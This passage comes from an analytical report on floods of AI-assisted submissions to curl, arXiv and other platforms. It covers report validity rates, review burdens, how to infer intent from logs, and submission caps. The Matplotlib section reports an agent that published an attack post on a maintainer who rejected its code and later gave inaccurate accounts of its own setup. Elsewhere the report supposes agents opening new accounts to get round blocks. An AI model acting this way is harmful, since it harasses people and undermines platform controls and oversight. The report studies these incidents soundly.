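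The number of valid reports therefore grew much faster than the total number of reports. At 3.5 reports a week, with 5% of them valid, the team would confirm about one vulnerability every six weeks. At seven a week, with 15.5% valid, it would confirm about one a week. The team can close a junk report once it rejects it, but for a valid one it still has to fix the flaw, find the version that introduced it, and publish a description.

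By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He wrote that the team had to handle reports about as fast as they arrived or the backlog would grow, which is the central condition in the queue model.

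Curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities. The previous record was 11, set after a professional audit in 2016 (Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek*). The team then refused new vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support (OpenNET's *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях*). Stenberg said the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed pending code changes, and returned to neglected parts of curl.

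The flood continued after the break. Late that September, 22 vulnerabilities were waiting for the October release, and Stenberg announced that number on 7 October in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). In his newsletter of 9 October, he wrote that the count had reached 24, a record for one release. The table compares the three releases.

| Release date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities published | Weeks since previous release | Average per week |
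|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 18 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 2 September | 10 | 10, including the break | 1.0 |
| 14 October | 24 | 6 | 4.0 |

Two days after the October release, the team had confirmed another five vulnerabilities (Stenberg's newsletter of 16 October). Then about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days that followed, and by 24 October the confirmed total had reached 13, according to that day's newsletter. Ten reports a day is about 20 times the rate of September 2025. If each report took two to eight hours, the range Robinson gave Axios, a week at that pace would require 140 to 560 hours of work, while seven people working 40 hours each on nothing else would have 280 hours.

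The team responded by moving most of the work into public view. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that every key maintainer felt overloaded and that the project had to act to survive. He doesn't expect each report to take less work, but more people can share it. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how outsiders can comment on whether a reported problem is a vulnerability and how serious it is. People can also check for duplicates before submitting a report. But attackers can also read about a flaw before users have a release that fixes it.

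On 5 November, curl received 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects and that curl had asked to join. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the team confirmed five (11.1%), all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. By 18 November, 11 of the bugs still needed a fix, and the team had not yet looked at 23 other findings that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs from the start. Across all sources, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November.

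### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The quality of reports to curl and the strain on its maintainers both rose. In early 2026 the bounty ended, the reporting channel changed twice, and AI tools kept improving, but the figures don't show how much each change contributed. Stenberg mainly credits the tools for the better reports. He told Elektroniktidningen that HackerOne had done basically nothing new that could explain the improvement, and that many projects outside HackerOne had seen it too.

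Ending the bounty may have raised the validity rate by discouraging people who hoped for easy money, but it doesn't explain why the number of valid reports also rose. If that number had stayed at its 2025 level, a rise in the validity rate from 5% to 15.5% would have meant a drop from 3.5 reports a week to about 1.1. The team instead received about seven a week. Better tools are the most likely reason for the extra valid reports, though more people may also have started looking. Since curl never combined the 2026 tools with a bounty, nobody can say how many invalid reports the money would still have attracted.

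The validity rate also depends on what the team counts as a vulnerability. On 17 April it confirmed a seventh vulnerability for its next release, then decided that it was only a bug (Stenberg's newsletter of 18 April). In a week with seven reports, one such decision changes the rate by 14 percentage points. The team has since raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11.1% rate in November doesn't show that reports had become worse.

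The share of reports that identify any real problem, whether a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, depends less on how the two are distinguished. It was 34% up to the end of 2023. Stenberg puts ordinary bugs at about 43% of reports earlier in 2026, and adding the 15–16% that were valid vulnerabilities gives about 58%. For the 45 findings from OSS Scanner, the share was 91%. By this measure quality clearly improved, but roughly two in five of the 2026 reports still described neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

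### What other maintainers report

HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Curl's report volume rose sharply over the four quarters before it ended its bounty, while the other projects' volumes stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspected that money explained much of curl's trouble, but the other projects paid too, so money can't be the whole reason that curl fared worse. At FOSDEM, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty described a 600% increase in junk reports.

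The later rise in good reports seems to be much more widespread. Elektroniktidningen reports that the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js backed up Stenberg's account in a LinkedIn discussion. When he asked on Mastodon, people from at least 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, git, Python and Ruby, said they had seen the same trend. Node.js and Ruby had both been in HackerOne's flat group, so by spring 2026 the increase had apparently reached projects that had escaped the earlier flood.

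Stenberg called his poll unscientific, and maintainers who were receiving many reports were probably more likely to answer it. The poll shows that the problem extends well beyond curl, but not how many projects have it or how severely. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects, and saw them keep receiving reports in July while curl took its break. Few maintainers have published numbers. OpenSSL's team has, but its count includes enquiries as well as reports.

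Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load-balancing software HAProxy, has also seen different people report the same flaw within days of each other. He said in the LinkedIn discussion that maintainers were gradually giving up embargoes (keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed) for flaws that widely available tools can find, because someone else could publish the same flaw the next day.

### Who reviews agents' code changes

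The evidence on code changes is more systematic, but it covers an earlier period and a different kind of sender. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 pull requests from May to July 2025 by three agents, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. Every repository had at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. In 78.9% of cases, one developer reviewed the agent's code, made any corrections and handled the merge, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. Adding the cases in which one person reviewed the code and left it unchanged brings the share to almost nine in ten.

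The typical repository received only one or two agent pull requests in the three months. Repositories with one to five contributors averaged 50.2, but a few very heavy users raised the average. If 95 out of 100 of these repositories received two each, the other five would need 966 each to reach that average. Only 25 projects in the sample generated agent pull requests as fast as a working developer produces code, by an industry benchmark.

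More pull requests didn't bring in more reviewers. Raida looked separately at small teams with over 30 agent pull requests and found that one person still handled most of them. Developers merged 81.2% of the pull requests that had a single reviewer and 80.3% of those that several people worked on. Single reviewers most often handled new features, while groups most often handled repairs, so the similar rates don't show that one reviewer is as good as several. The study also didn't check whether anyone had to undo or fix the code after the merge.

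Help Net Security describes the usual routine as a developer prompting an agent, waiting for its pull request, editing a few lines and merging it. The developer asked for the change and knows its purpose. A maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger has neither advantage, so a merge rate of about 80% is probably weak evidence about unsolicited contributions.

Pull requests from outsiders became a problem at curl later than security reports did. In January 2026 Stenberg wasn't worried about them, because about 200 automated checks could reject a bad change before anyone spent time on it. By October he was seeing a steep rise in AI-assisted changes of mixed quality, often with long generated explanations. He suspected that some contributors didn't understand the code their agents had written, and such code can still pass the automated checks. The project limited each contributor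 to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

### The security case for accepting more reports

Attackers can look for unreported vulnerabilities with the same tools as everyone else. In May, Stenberg warned that projects that don't scan their code with AI give attackers the time and opportunity to find what the maintainers missed, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026). By then AI tools had led to 200–300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. The June release fixed a vulnerability that had been in the code since 2001 (SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*).

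The best example of why the reports are worth reading arrived on 15 September. Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading data to it. In some circumstances, curl released a piece of memory, and the server could fill it with data before curl used it again. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was only the third flaw with that rating that curl had published since 2021. Stenberg explains in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) that a successful attack would need an unlikely combination of conditions, and that most attempts would only crash the program.

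Maintainers can't find everything by scanning the code themselves. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report in curl. The security company Aisle then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, which led to six CVEs, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Aisle is advertising its product, but the example matters for defence because an attacker may also have a tool that the maintainers haven't tried. Aisle's result also weakens Valsorda's argument that outside reports add little once maintainers can run the same models.

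In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore anything that involved AI, because the reports are typically accurate and leaving real flaws in place would betray curl's users. He and some colleagues also sell support for curl, and their contracts require them to provide secure releases. They cannot avoid dealing with a minor vulnerability by refusing it a CVE number, because the CVE system allows appeals and someone else would issue one.

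The argument against accepting every report is that most of them do little to protect anyone. Stenberg says many AI-found flaws need a combination of settings that no real program is likely to use. Others would cause a failure every time, so a developer would notice them before release. For each flaw that counts as a vulnerability, the team still has to write an advisory, and organisations around the world have to decide whether to update. Publishing fixes also brings in more reports, because researchers give each new batch of fixes to their models to look for similar mistakes.

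The July break offers a little evidence on the risk of turning reports away. Nobody needed an emergency CVE number. No company bought a support contract to keep its access to the team, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried. He also wrote that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. If Tong's report had arrived on 1 July and the team had kept strictly to its rules, nobody would have read it for 33 days.

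Much of the strain comes from ordinary bugs that arrive as security reports. In September, Aisle sent curl 160 bugs that it said were not vulnerabilities, and Stenberg's newsletter of 25 September describes the team fixing them in whatever order it liked, with no deadline. Anthropic's November email presented 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, so maintainers had to assess the security risk of each one. With accurate labels, the team would have had nine security claims to check instead of 45. But Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem, so a sender's own rating gives the team little help in deciding what to read first.

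The scanner that found curl's most serious flaw in three years also sent those 45 findings, so the team can't separate valuable reports from trivial ones just by choosing which tools to trust. On 18 November Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

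## Why logs rarely show what was intended

When curl received 45 findings in one email, the team knew which service had sent them because it had asked to join that service. Most platforms know much less about the sender of a sudden flood. They have to work out from a log of requests whether the sender is a broken program, a spammer or a productive contributor. The right response depends on which it is. A message to the operator may stop a broken program, but a spammer will ignore it, and a productive contributor may only need to slow down.

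### What each side records

A platform's log can hold five things about a submission:

- the account that sent it
- the time it arrived
- the network address it came from
- the content
- the platform's response, such as a confirmation or an error code

Accounts and network addresses don't reliably identify an operator, because one operator can open many accounts, and many operators can share an address if their agents run on the same cloud service. Ordinary web server logs leave out the text of a submission, so someone has to match each entry with a copy stored elsewhere. The logged response shows what the platform sent back, but not whether the agent received it or interpreted it correctly. Retry loops often start when an agent misses or misreads a response.

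Only the operator has the instructions, the text the model produced at each step, and the code that decided what to do after an error. These records can leave little doubt about the purpose. The security company CloudSEK found an operator's server with well over 100,000 files, including transcripts of agent sessions, configuration files and a folder for each target. Over a few days in July, the operator had combined the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets into larger datasets. CloudSEK could read these files only because the operator had left them open to anyone on the internet.

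The company that supplies the model may hold a third set of records of what the model received and produced. Those records stop when the operator switches to another company's model, and they don't exist if the operator runs an open model on their own computer.

### Three causes, one log

Suppose a software project's log shows that a new account submitted 60 bug reports in two hours, one every two minutes. Each names a different function in the same file and describes the same mistake, a missing check on input length. The wording varies. The platform accepted all 60 and returned a confirmation each time. At least three different sets of operator records would fit this log.

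| Cause | What the operator asked for | What the operator's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | A report on one bug | The tool loses every confirmation, and the model rewrites the report and names another function before trying again |
| Spam | As many reports as possible, in the hope of a payment | The model writes 60 reports without running the program |
| Sound work | A report on every bug the agent can reproduce | The agent runs 60 tests, and the program fails each one |

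Maintainers could check the code, but 60 reports at two hours each would take 120 hours, and the result might still not identify the cause. If the same mistake does occur throughout the file, all 60 reports are correct whether they came from sound work, a loop or a spammer, because the loop and the spammer would have guessed right. If most of the reports are wrong, sound work is unlikely, but the maintainers still can't tell a loop from spam.

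The regular two-minute gaps don't help either. They suggest that software sent the reports, which is true in every row of the table.

### How rewording loses its value as evidence

According to Bayes' theorem, how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate depends on how much more often the evidence appears under one explanation than under another. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every flood is either deliberate or the result of a fault, and that 20% are deliberate. This figure and those that follow are illustrative.

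Before AI agents, rewording suggested that a spammer was trying to get past a filter. Suppose 80% of deliberate floods contain reworded repeats, compared with 5% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 floods, 200 are deliberate, and 160 of those contain rewording. The other 800 are faulty, and 40 of those contain rewording. A moderator who sees rewording is therefore looking at one of 200 floods, of which 160 are deliberate:

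(0.8 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 80%

But an AI agent stuck in a retry loop may also reword its submissions. If faulty agents reword as often as spammers do, 640 of the 800 faulty floods contain rewording. Together with the 160 deliberate floods that contain it, that makes 800 reworded floods, so the estimated chance that the flood is deliberate stays at 20%. It would be 50% if one faulty agent in five reworded, and 33% if two in five did.

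Exact copies also stop being evidence about intent if faulty agents reword as often as spammers. Under the first set of figures, 40 deliberate floods and 760 faulty ones contain no rewording, so exact copies lower the estimated chance that a flood is deliberate from 20% to 5%. With equal rewording rates, the numbers are 40 and 160, and the estimate stays at 20%.

If a moderator learned to treat rewording as evasion and kept doing so under the second set of figures, four in every five of their accusations would be wrong. To find out how often faulty agents reword, a platform would have to ask the operators behind a sample of past floods. Even then the figure would be biased, because operators with an innocent explanation would be the most likely to answer.

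### A blocked user at arXiv

An ordinary mistake can also make an innocent sender look abusive. arXiv has an API that lets software search its collection of papers. In *API access blocked*, Anthony (2026) told the API's discussion group that in May 2026 arXiv began answering all his requests with error code 429 ("too many requests"), even when he asked for a single result.

Neil Anthony was setting up a personal tool to find papers on quantum machine learning when arXiv blocked his requests. He planned to fetch about 25 results in each of five categories, once a day or once a week. If each category took one request, that would be at most five requests a day. He thought a malformed query had probably contributed to the block, and had since corrected it. arXiv replied six days later but didn't confirm this. It said that such limits expire by themselves and that staff would probably need his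 network address to find the requests.

In a server's logs, a badly written hobby program can look like the start of an attempt to copy the whole archive. Anthony therefore added a five-second delay between his program's requests, and a description of the program with a contact address. These changes make a sender easier to deal with, but someone copying the archive could make them too, and a program's author can write any description they like.

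arXiv was also under pressure from other users. On the day of its reply to Anthony, Maltzan (2026), in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, announced that very high API use was straining the servers and that arXiv would delay any increase in its limits. A member of the group presumed that AI companies were behind the heavy use. Maltzan had not said who was responsible, and high volume alone wouldn't show it.

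Each of the three links in the same announcement ended in a tag that named ChatGPT as the source, and a reader asked why. Maltzan replied that he had used ChatGPT to check his grammar and it must have added the tag. "I'm not a bot," he wrote. A filter that treated the tag as a sign of an agent would have flagged a staff member's announcement.

### Signals that may still help

A sender's response to errors can give some evidence of intent. If a platform answers every request with "submissions are closed", a spammer has a good reason to move on, because further attempts cost money and can't earn any. An agent that keeps trying for hours is therefore more likely to be faulty. Stopping after the first refusal is much weaker evidence of intent, because a sensible spammer or a well-built agent could do the same.

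Platforms can also ask the sender to stop. An agent that ignores the request may be unable to read it, for example if its software collects error codes but not comments. Platforms learn more if they ask the operator and get a reply. An operator who acknowledges the problem but lets the agent carry on for another week has chosen to let the flood continue, whatever first caused it.

A new account after a block is stronger evidence, because a simple retry loop keeps using the same account. Suppose 40% of deliberate floods resume from a new account, compared with 4% of faulty ones. Seeing a new account would then raise the estimated probability that a flood was deliberate from 20% to 71%. But an agent told to overcome obstacles might register a new account without its operator's knowledge. If 20% of faulty floods resumed that way, the estimate would rise only to 33%.

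Who stands to gain from a submission can also suggest why it was made. Many of the tea.xyz packages contained wallet addresses that pointed to people hoping for tokens, and anyone could read those addresses without access to the publisher's private records. Motive is harder to infer when the reward is a reputation or a future job, because honest contributors want those too.

Several signals together can be convincing, but only if they are independent. If two independent signals are each ten times as common in deliberate floods as in others, the first raises the estimated probability that a flood was deliberate from 20% to 71%, and the second raises it to 96%. This calculation fails if both signals have the same cause. For example, an operator's instruction never to give up may lead an agent both to reword its submissions and to open new accounts. The second signal then adds little to the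 first, and the estimate should stay closer to 71%.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 left an unusually detailed public record. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that an account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request in response to a Matplotlib issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a possible small speed improvement. Shambaugh closed the pull request, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

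Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had spent longer writing up this issue than the change would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it. At first he saw two possible explanations for the attack. Someone might have told the agent to retaliate, directly or in its standing instructions, or the behaviour might have emerged from harmless instructions that the agent itself had edited.

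The timing of the account's GitHub activity doesn't show whether the agent chose to attack Shambaugh or a person told it to. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is strong evidence that software was operating the account, since hardly anyone works for 59 hours without a break. But a person could have typed an order to attack him in less than a minute, at any point in those eight hours, without changing the pattern.

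The operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, they called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and write a blog about its work. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reactions, they told it to "act more professional". The Decoder reports that they also apologised, although Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted. They didn't explain why they had left the agent running for another six days.

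The operator also released the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw, the program that ran the agent, uses this file to define an agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, push back when necessary, champion free speech and not be an asshole. Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

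After reading the statement, he estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person had written the post or prompted a chatbot to write it.

As evidence that the agent acted autonomously, Shambaugh points out that the research and two posts of about 1,000 words appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. The agent then apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit someone who wanted to cause trouble. Against this, the operator is anonymous, could have invented both the statement and the file, and could have messaged the agent at any time. The only available activity record is GitHub's. For the third possibility, Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced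 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

Much of the evidence for autonomy only counts against the third possibility, that a person wrote the text. The speed, the long hours and the machine-like style all suggest that a model wrote it, but a model would also have written it if the operator had ordered the attack in one sentence. Choosing between the first two possibilities depends mainly on the operator's word and on guesses about how a troublemaker would behave, so the gap between 75% and 20% has less support than the long list of evidence suggests.

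In this case, looking for whoever profited could also mislead. Someone created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN one or two hours after the story began to spread widely. The operator could have done this, but Shambaugh thinks it was more likely opportunists with no connection to the agent. Because the coin appeared after the story had spread, it is weak evidence of an earlier plan.

### Whose intention?

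Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. The prompt would help, but it may contain text from several sources, and its author may not have foreseen the result.

The operator said they wanted the agent to get useful code accepted. Someone can be careless about how an agent treats people without wanting it to attack them. The iLands founder similarly said that nobody had orchestrated his platform's emails. In both cases, denying that anyone gave an order doesn't address what the set-up encouraged.

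OpenClaw's developers wrote some of the instructions in a default file, which tells an agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. It also invites the agent to edit the file as it learns, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions. The operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. Shambaugh noticed that some lines contained spelling mistakes and sounded human, while many others resembled AI writing. A dated copy of every version, with a record of who made each change, could have shown who wrote each line.

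Strangers can also influence an agent, because it reads what they write. The operator said that MJ Rathbun had spent some time early on at Moltbook, where other accounts' posts became part of its model's input. If someone had posted a comment telling it to apologise, the apology would also be weaker evidence of the operator's motives.

Strangers took a more active part in a case on DN42, a hobby network whose members practise routing internet traffic. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account. On 9 May 2026 a user called JertLinc3522 asked the administrators for help with joining. The user introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose operator wanted an index of the network. It said that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, and that its key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire the following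 week.

Members of DN42 disagreed about the purpose of the request to index their network. In the network's chat, one suspected that the agent wanted to scan every machine for ways to break in. Another thought the message didn't sound like an agent's and suspected a scam, but couldn't see what anyone would gain from it. Lan Tian writes that scans are fairly common on DN42 and that many participants don't object to them. People usually announce a scan in advance, let others opt out and keep the rate of requests reasonable. The request could therefore have come from curiosity or from an intent to attack.

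Participants then began to steer the agent. Lan Tian describes "gaslighting" it, wasting its outgoing AWS traffic, and setting tarpits, which are traps meant to keep an automated visitor busy. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received an AWS bill for $6,531.30. A log of the agent's traffic wouldn't show how much of it resulted from other people's efforts to waste it, so the activity could look like a reckless plan or a runaway loop.

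People may also attribute a goal to the model itself. Shambaugh suggested that the agent had interpreted the rejection as an attack on its identity and its aim of being helpful. A researcher could test part of this explanation by giving the same model the same rejection 100 times with the line "Don't stand down" in its instructions, and 100 times without it. If it wrote 30 hostile posts with the line and two without, the line would clearly have contributed, but the experiment would not show whether the operator had hoped for that behaviour. The researcher would also need to know which model to test, and the operator had switched between several models from different companies. According to the operator, this also kept any one company from seeing everything the agent did.

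What would have prevented the attack depends on whether the operator ordered it. If the operator did, milder default instructions would have made little difference, but if nobody did, a rule that the operator must approve each blog post could have stopped it. Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation matters less than many people think, because either way agents can harass people with little effort. That is true for the person under attack, and a platform can remove an abusive post without knowing who wanted it.

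### Asking the agent

An agent can usually produce a reason for what it did, but that reason is weak evidence of what was intended. In a later comment, MJ Rathbun wrote that after the Matplotlib incident its operator had told it not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers. But it also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against relying on it much.

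A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes a bug report, by producing text that fits its context. It can give a plausible reason even if something else caused the action. According to MJ Rathbun's instruction file, each session started fresh, with files as the agent's only memory, so an explanation written days later would have depended on whatever notes the agent had kept. The operator also switched models, so the model that explained an action may not have been the one that took it.

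Text that a model produces before it acts is more useful because it can influence the action, but it may omit something that mattered, so even an operator's full transcript needs interpretation.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can establish who sent a request much more reliably than a name or a network address. The operator's software creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Before sending a submission, it uses the private key to compute a signature from the text and the time. The platform checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the text or the time, and the signed time lets the platform reject copies of old requests.

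A valid signature therefore shows that someone or something with the private key signed that exact submission. It doesn't show that a person read the submission first, because an agent can use the key on its own, and so can a thief who has copied it. It also doesn't show what the agent's instructions were. All three causes in the earlier table could produce 60 valid signatures.

Shambaugh used a similar idea when looking for MJ Rathbun's operator. He asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, but not reveal their name or whether they had ordered the attack.

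Knowing the sender still has practical uses. If each agent's identifier led to an operator the platform had verified, a maintainer could contact that operator, and a blocked operator would find it harder to return under another name. Shambaugh calls for rules that would make agents identifiable and their owners traceable. Maltzan expects arXiv to introduce API keys, strings that a program sends with each request to identify its account. A key would have helped staff find Anthony's requests without his network address, but they would still have had to work out why his program sent them.

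Operators could also preserve evidence of their instructions by sending a cryptographic hash of the instruction file every day to an independent service that records the date. After an incident, the operator could release the file, and anyone could check it against that day's hash. This would make it hard to invent a harmless file afterwards, but it would not cover messages the operator typed to the agent separately.

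### Two legal rules

One provision of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, information, code or a command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. The act defines damage to include making data or a system less available, so overloading a server could qualify. But a prosecutor has to prove that the sender meant to cause the damage.

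The operator of a faulty agent did not intend to damage the platform. Even a spammer may not have intended to, since someone who hopes for a payment needs the platform to keep working. A log of a million requests could show that the server failed and which account was responsible without proving the intent that this offence requires. Other provisions of the act cover reckless and unintended damage, but only if someone intentionally gained access without authorisation.

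The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 gives senders of commercial email ten business days to stop after a recipient opts out. If someone opts out of an agent's sales offers on 1 June and receives another on 30 June, those two dates are enough to show that the sender missed the deadline. The sender has broken the rule whether the operator ignored the request or the agent lost its list of people who had opted out.

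The rule applies to a sender who "initiates" a message, which includes originating it or getting another person to send it. An operator might still dispute responsibility by arguing that the agent chose the recipient and wrote the email by itself. That argument looks weak if the agent was using the operator's account to sell the operator's services, but Congress wrote the definition long before agents could choose recipients or write emails.

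The opt-out rule is easier to apply because it ignores intent, but it covers only a small part of the problem. It doesn't apply to bug reports, research papers or code changes. It also allows the first message, so 40 operators could each have an agent send the same person one offer without breaking the rule.

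## How platforms limit submissions, and whom the limits shut out

Platforms often have to respond to a flood of submissions before they know what caused it, so most of their limits apply to every sender, including broken agents, spammers and people with a lot of good work to submit. Operators can program their agents to stop, but a platform can't count on strangers to do so.

### arXiv's two-paper limit

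On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, in all subjects combined. A submitter can also have no more than three papers under consideration at once, a rule that dates from 2024, according to The Insider (2026). arXiv counts papers towards the monthly limit as follows:

- A rejected paper counts, because moderators had to spend time on it.
- A paper with several authors counts only for the person who uploads it.
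- A paper that the submitter deletes before publication doesn't count.
- A paper still under review from an earlier month doesn't reduce the next month's allowance.

Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week, which starts after the fifth version.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the change for arXiv and called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restrained the few people who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

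arXiv's moderators are volunteers who check whether a paper is suitable, without peer-reviewing it. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts their number at between 150 and 300, which works out at four to nine papers each per day, weekends included. Checking has also become slower. Data & Society describes moderators who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and now face fluent papers that turn out to be meaningless only on a careful reading.

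Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many low-quality papers. He said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Moderators could already choose to limit such authors. With a fixed limit on submissions, they don't have to decide whom to limit, and the same rule applies to everyone.

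Submissions still rose in the limit's first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September. Growth had averaged about 3.5% a month over the previous year, based on the 26,646 submissions that RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* reports for September 2025. One month is too little to judge the limit by, and submissions might have risen more without it.

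A cap on submissions per person removes only the papers that prolific submitters send beyond the limit. Suppose that in one month 900 people submit one paper each, 80 submit two and 20 submit ten. A monthly cap of two cuts the total from 1,260 to 1,100, but 160 new people with one paper each would bring it back to 1,260. Moderators might still be better off, because if Dietterich is right, the 160 papers that the cap removed were worse than average.

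Avasthi (2026) makes the fullest case against the rule, in a post that Claude organised from her complaints and she then revised. She argues that the rule blocks a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters. An annual allowance of 24 papers would permit the same volume without blocking either, although a spammer could then send all 24 on the first day. She also objects that a moderator's mistaken rejection uses up half an author's allowance for the month. That is a real problem, but if rejections didn't count, a spammer could keep sending papers until two got through.

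Avasthi also objects that the cap applies to everyone, although arXiv blames a small group. Submissions to its artificial-intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while submissions elsewhere on arXiv doubled. A tighter limit in that category alone would be better targeted, but authors could respond by submitting their papers under a related subject, and moderators would have to move them back.

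The cap works well against an agent stuck in a retry loop. One that would have sent 3,600 copies of a paper gets only two into the queue. Its operator may then have no slots left for a different paper that month, unless they notice and delete a copy before publication.

### Extra accounts and other caps

Only the uploader uses up a slot, so co-authors can take turns uploading. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi points out that the tactic works equally well for a paper mill, a business that sells fake research papers. A mill needs 25 submitters to upload 50 papers a month.

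How much a cap slows a paper mill depends on what an account costs and how long it lasts. If an account costs $50 to set up and lasts six months, the mill can use it to submit 12 papers, which adds about $4 to the cost of each. If arXiv bans the account after its first paper, the account adds $50 to the cost of that paper. A cap therefore works much better on a platform that makes new accounts hard to get.

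The machine-learning conference ICLR limits papers from new submitters in its policy for 2027. It also bars any author from appearing on more than 20 submissions, partly to stop people from using co-authors to get round the first limit. The organisers acknowledge that many papers from new submitters had been excellent, although their acceptance rate was well below average. The 20-paper limit can also hurt the head of a large research group whose students all have papers ready, and it gives research groups a reason to leave a deserving author off a paper.

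Caps can do more damage when the submission is a security report. A preprint loses little by waiting until next month, but if a security report has to wait, an attacker may find the flaw in the meantime. Apple caps bug reports, and the firm Bynario says the cap prevented it from reporting a real flaw. This is Bynario's account, but any such cap could cause the same problem.

A company might allow each sender five open reports. A researcher who has used all five and then finds a much more serious flaw can wait, open a second account or publish the flaw. If the company let them swap the new report for one of the five, its reviewers would have the same number of reports to read and would see the serious flaw sooner. Swapping relies on senders to judge severity, but they have less reason to exaggerate when a new report replaces one of their own.

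Some platforms cap requests instead of submissions, which can restrict people who submit nothing. In May 2026, Montgomery (2026), writing from the Perimeter Institute, a physics research centre in Canada, asked arXiv for a higher limit. arXiv's throttling had suspended the software the institute used to collect papers. The delay that Maltzan announced two weeks later applied to this request.

Caps per sender also do little when thousands of senders each submit one item, which calls for a limit per recipient.

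### Deposits

Curl dealt with junk reports by removing the reward. A deposit leaves the reward in place and makes the sender pay for being wrong. The sender puts down an amount D with each submission and gets it back if reviewers accept the work. If p is again the chance of success, v the reward and c the cost of an attempt, the sender's average gain per attempt is

p × v − c − (1 − p) × D

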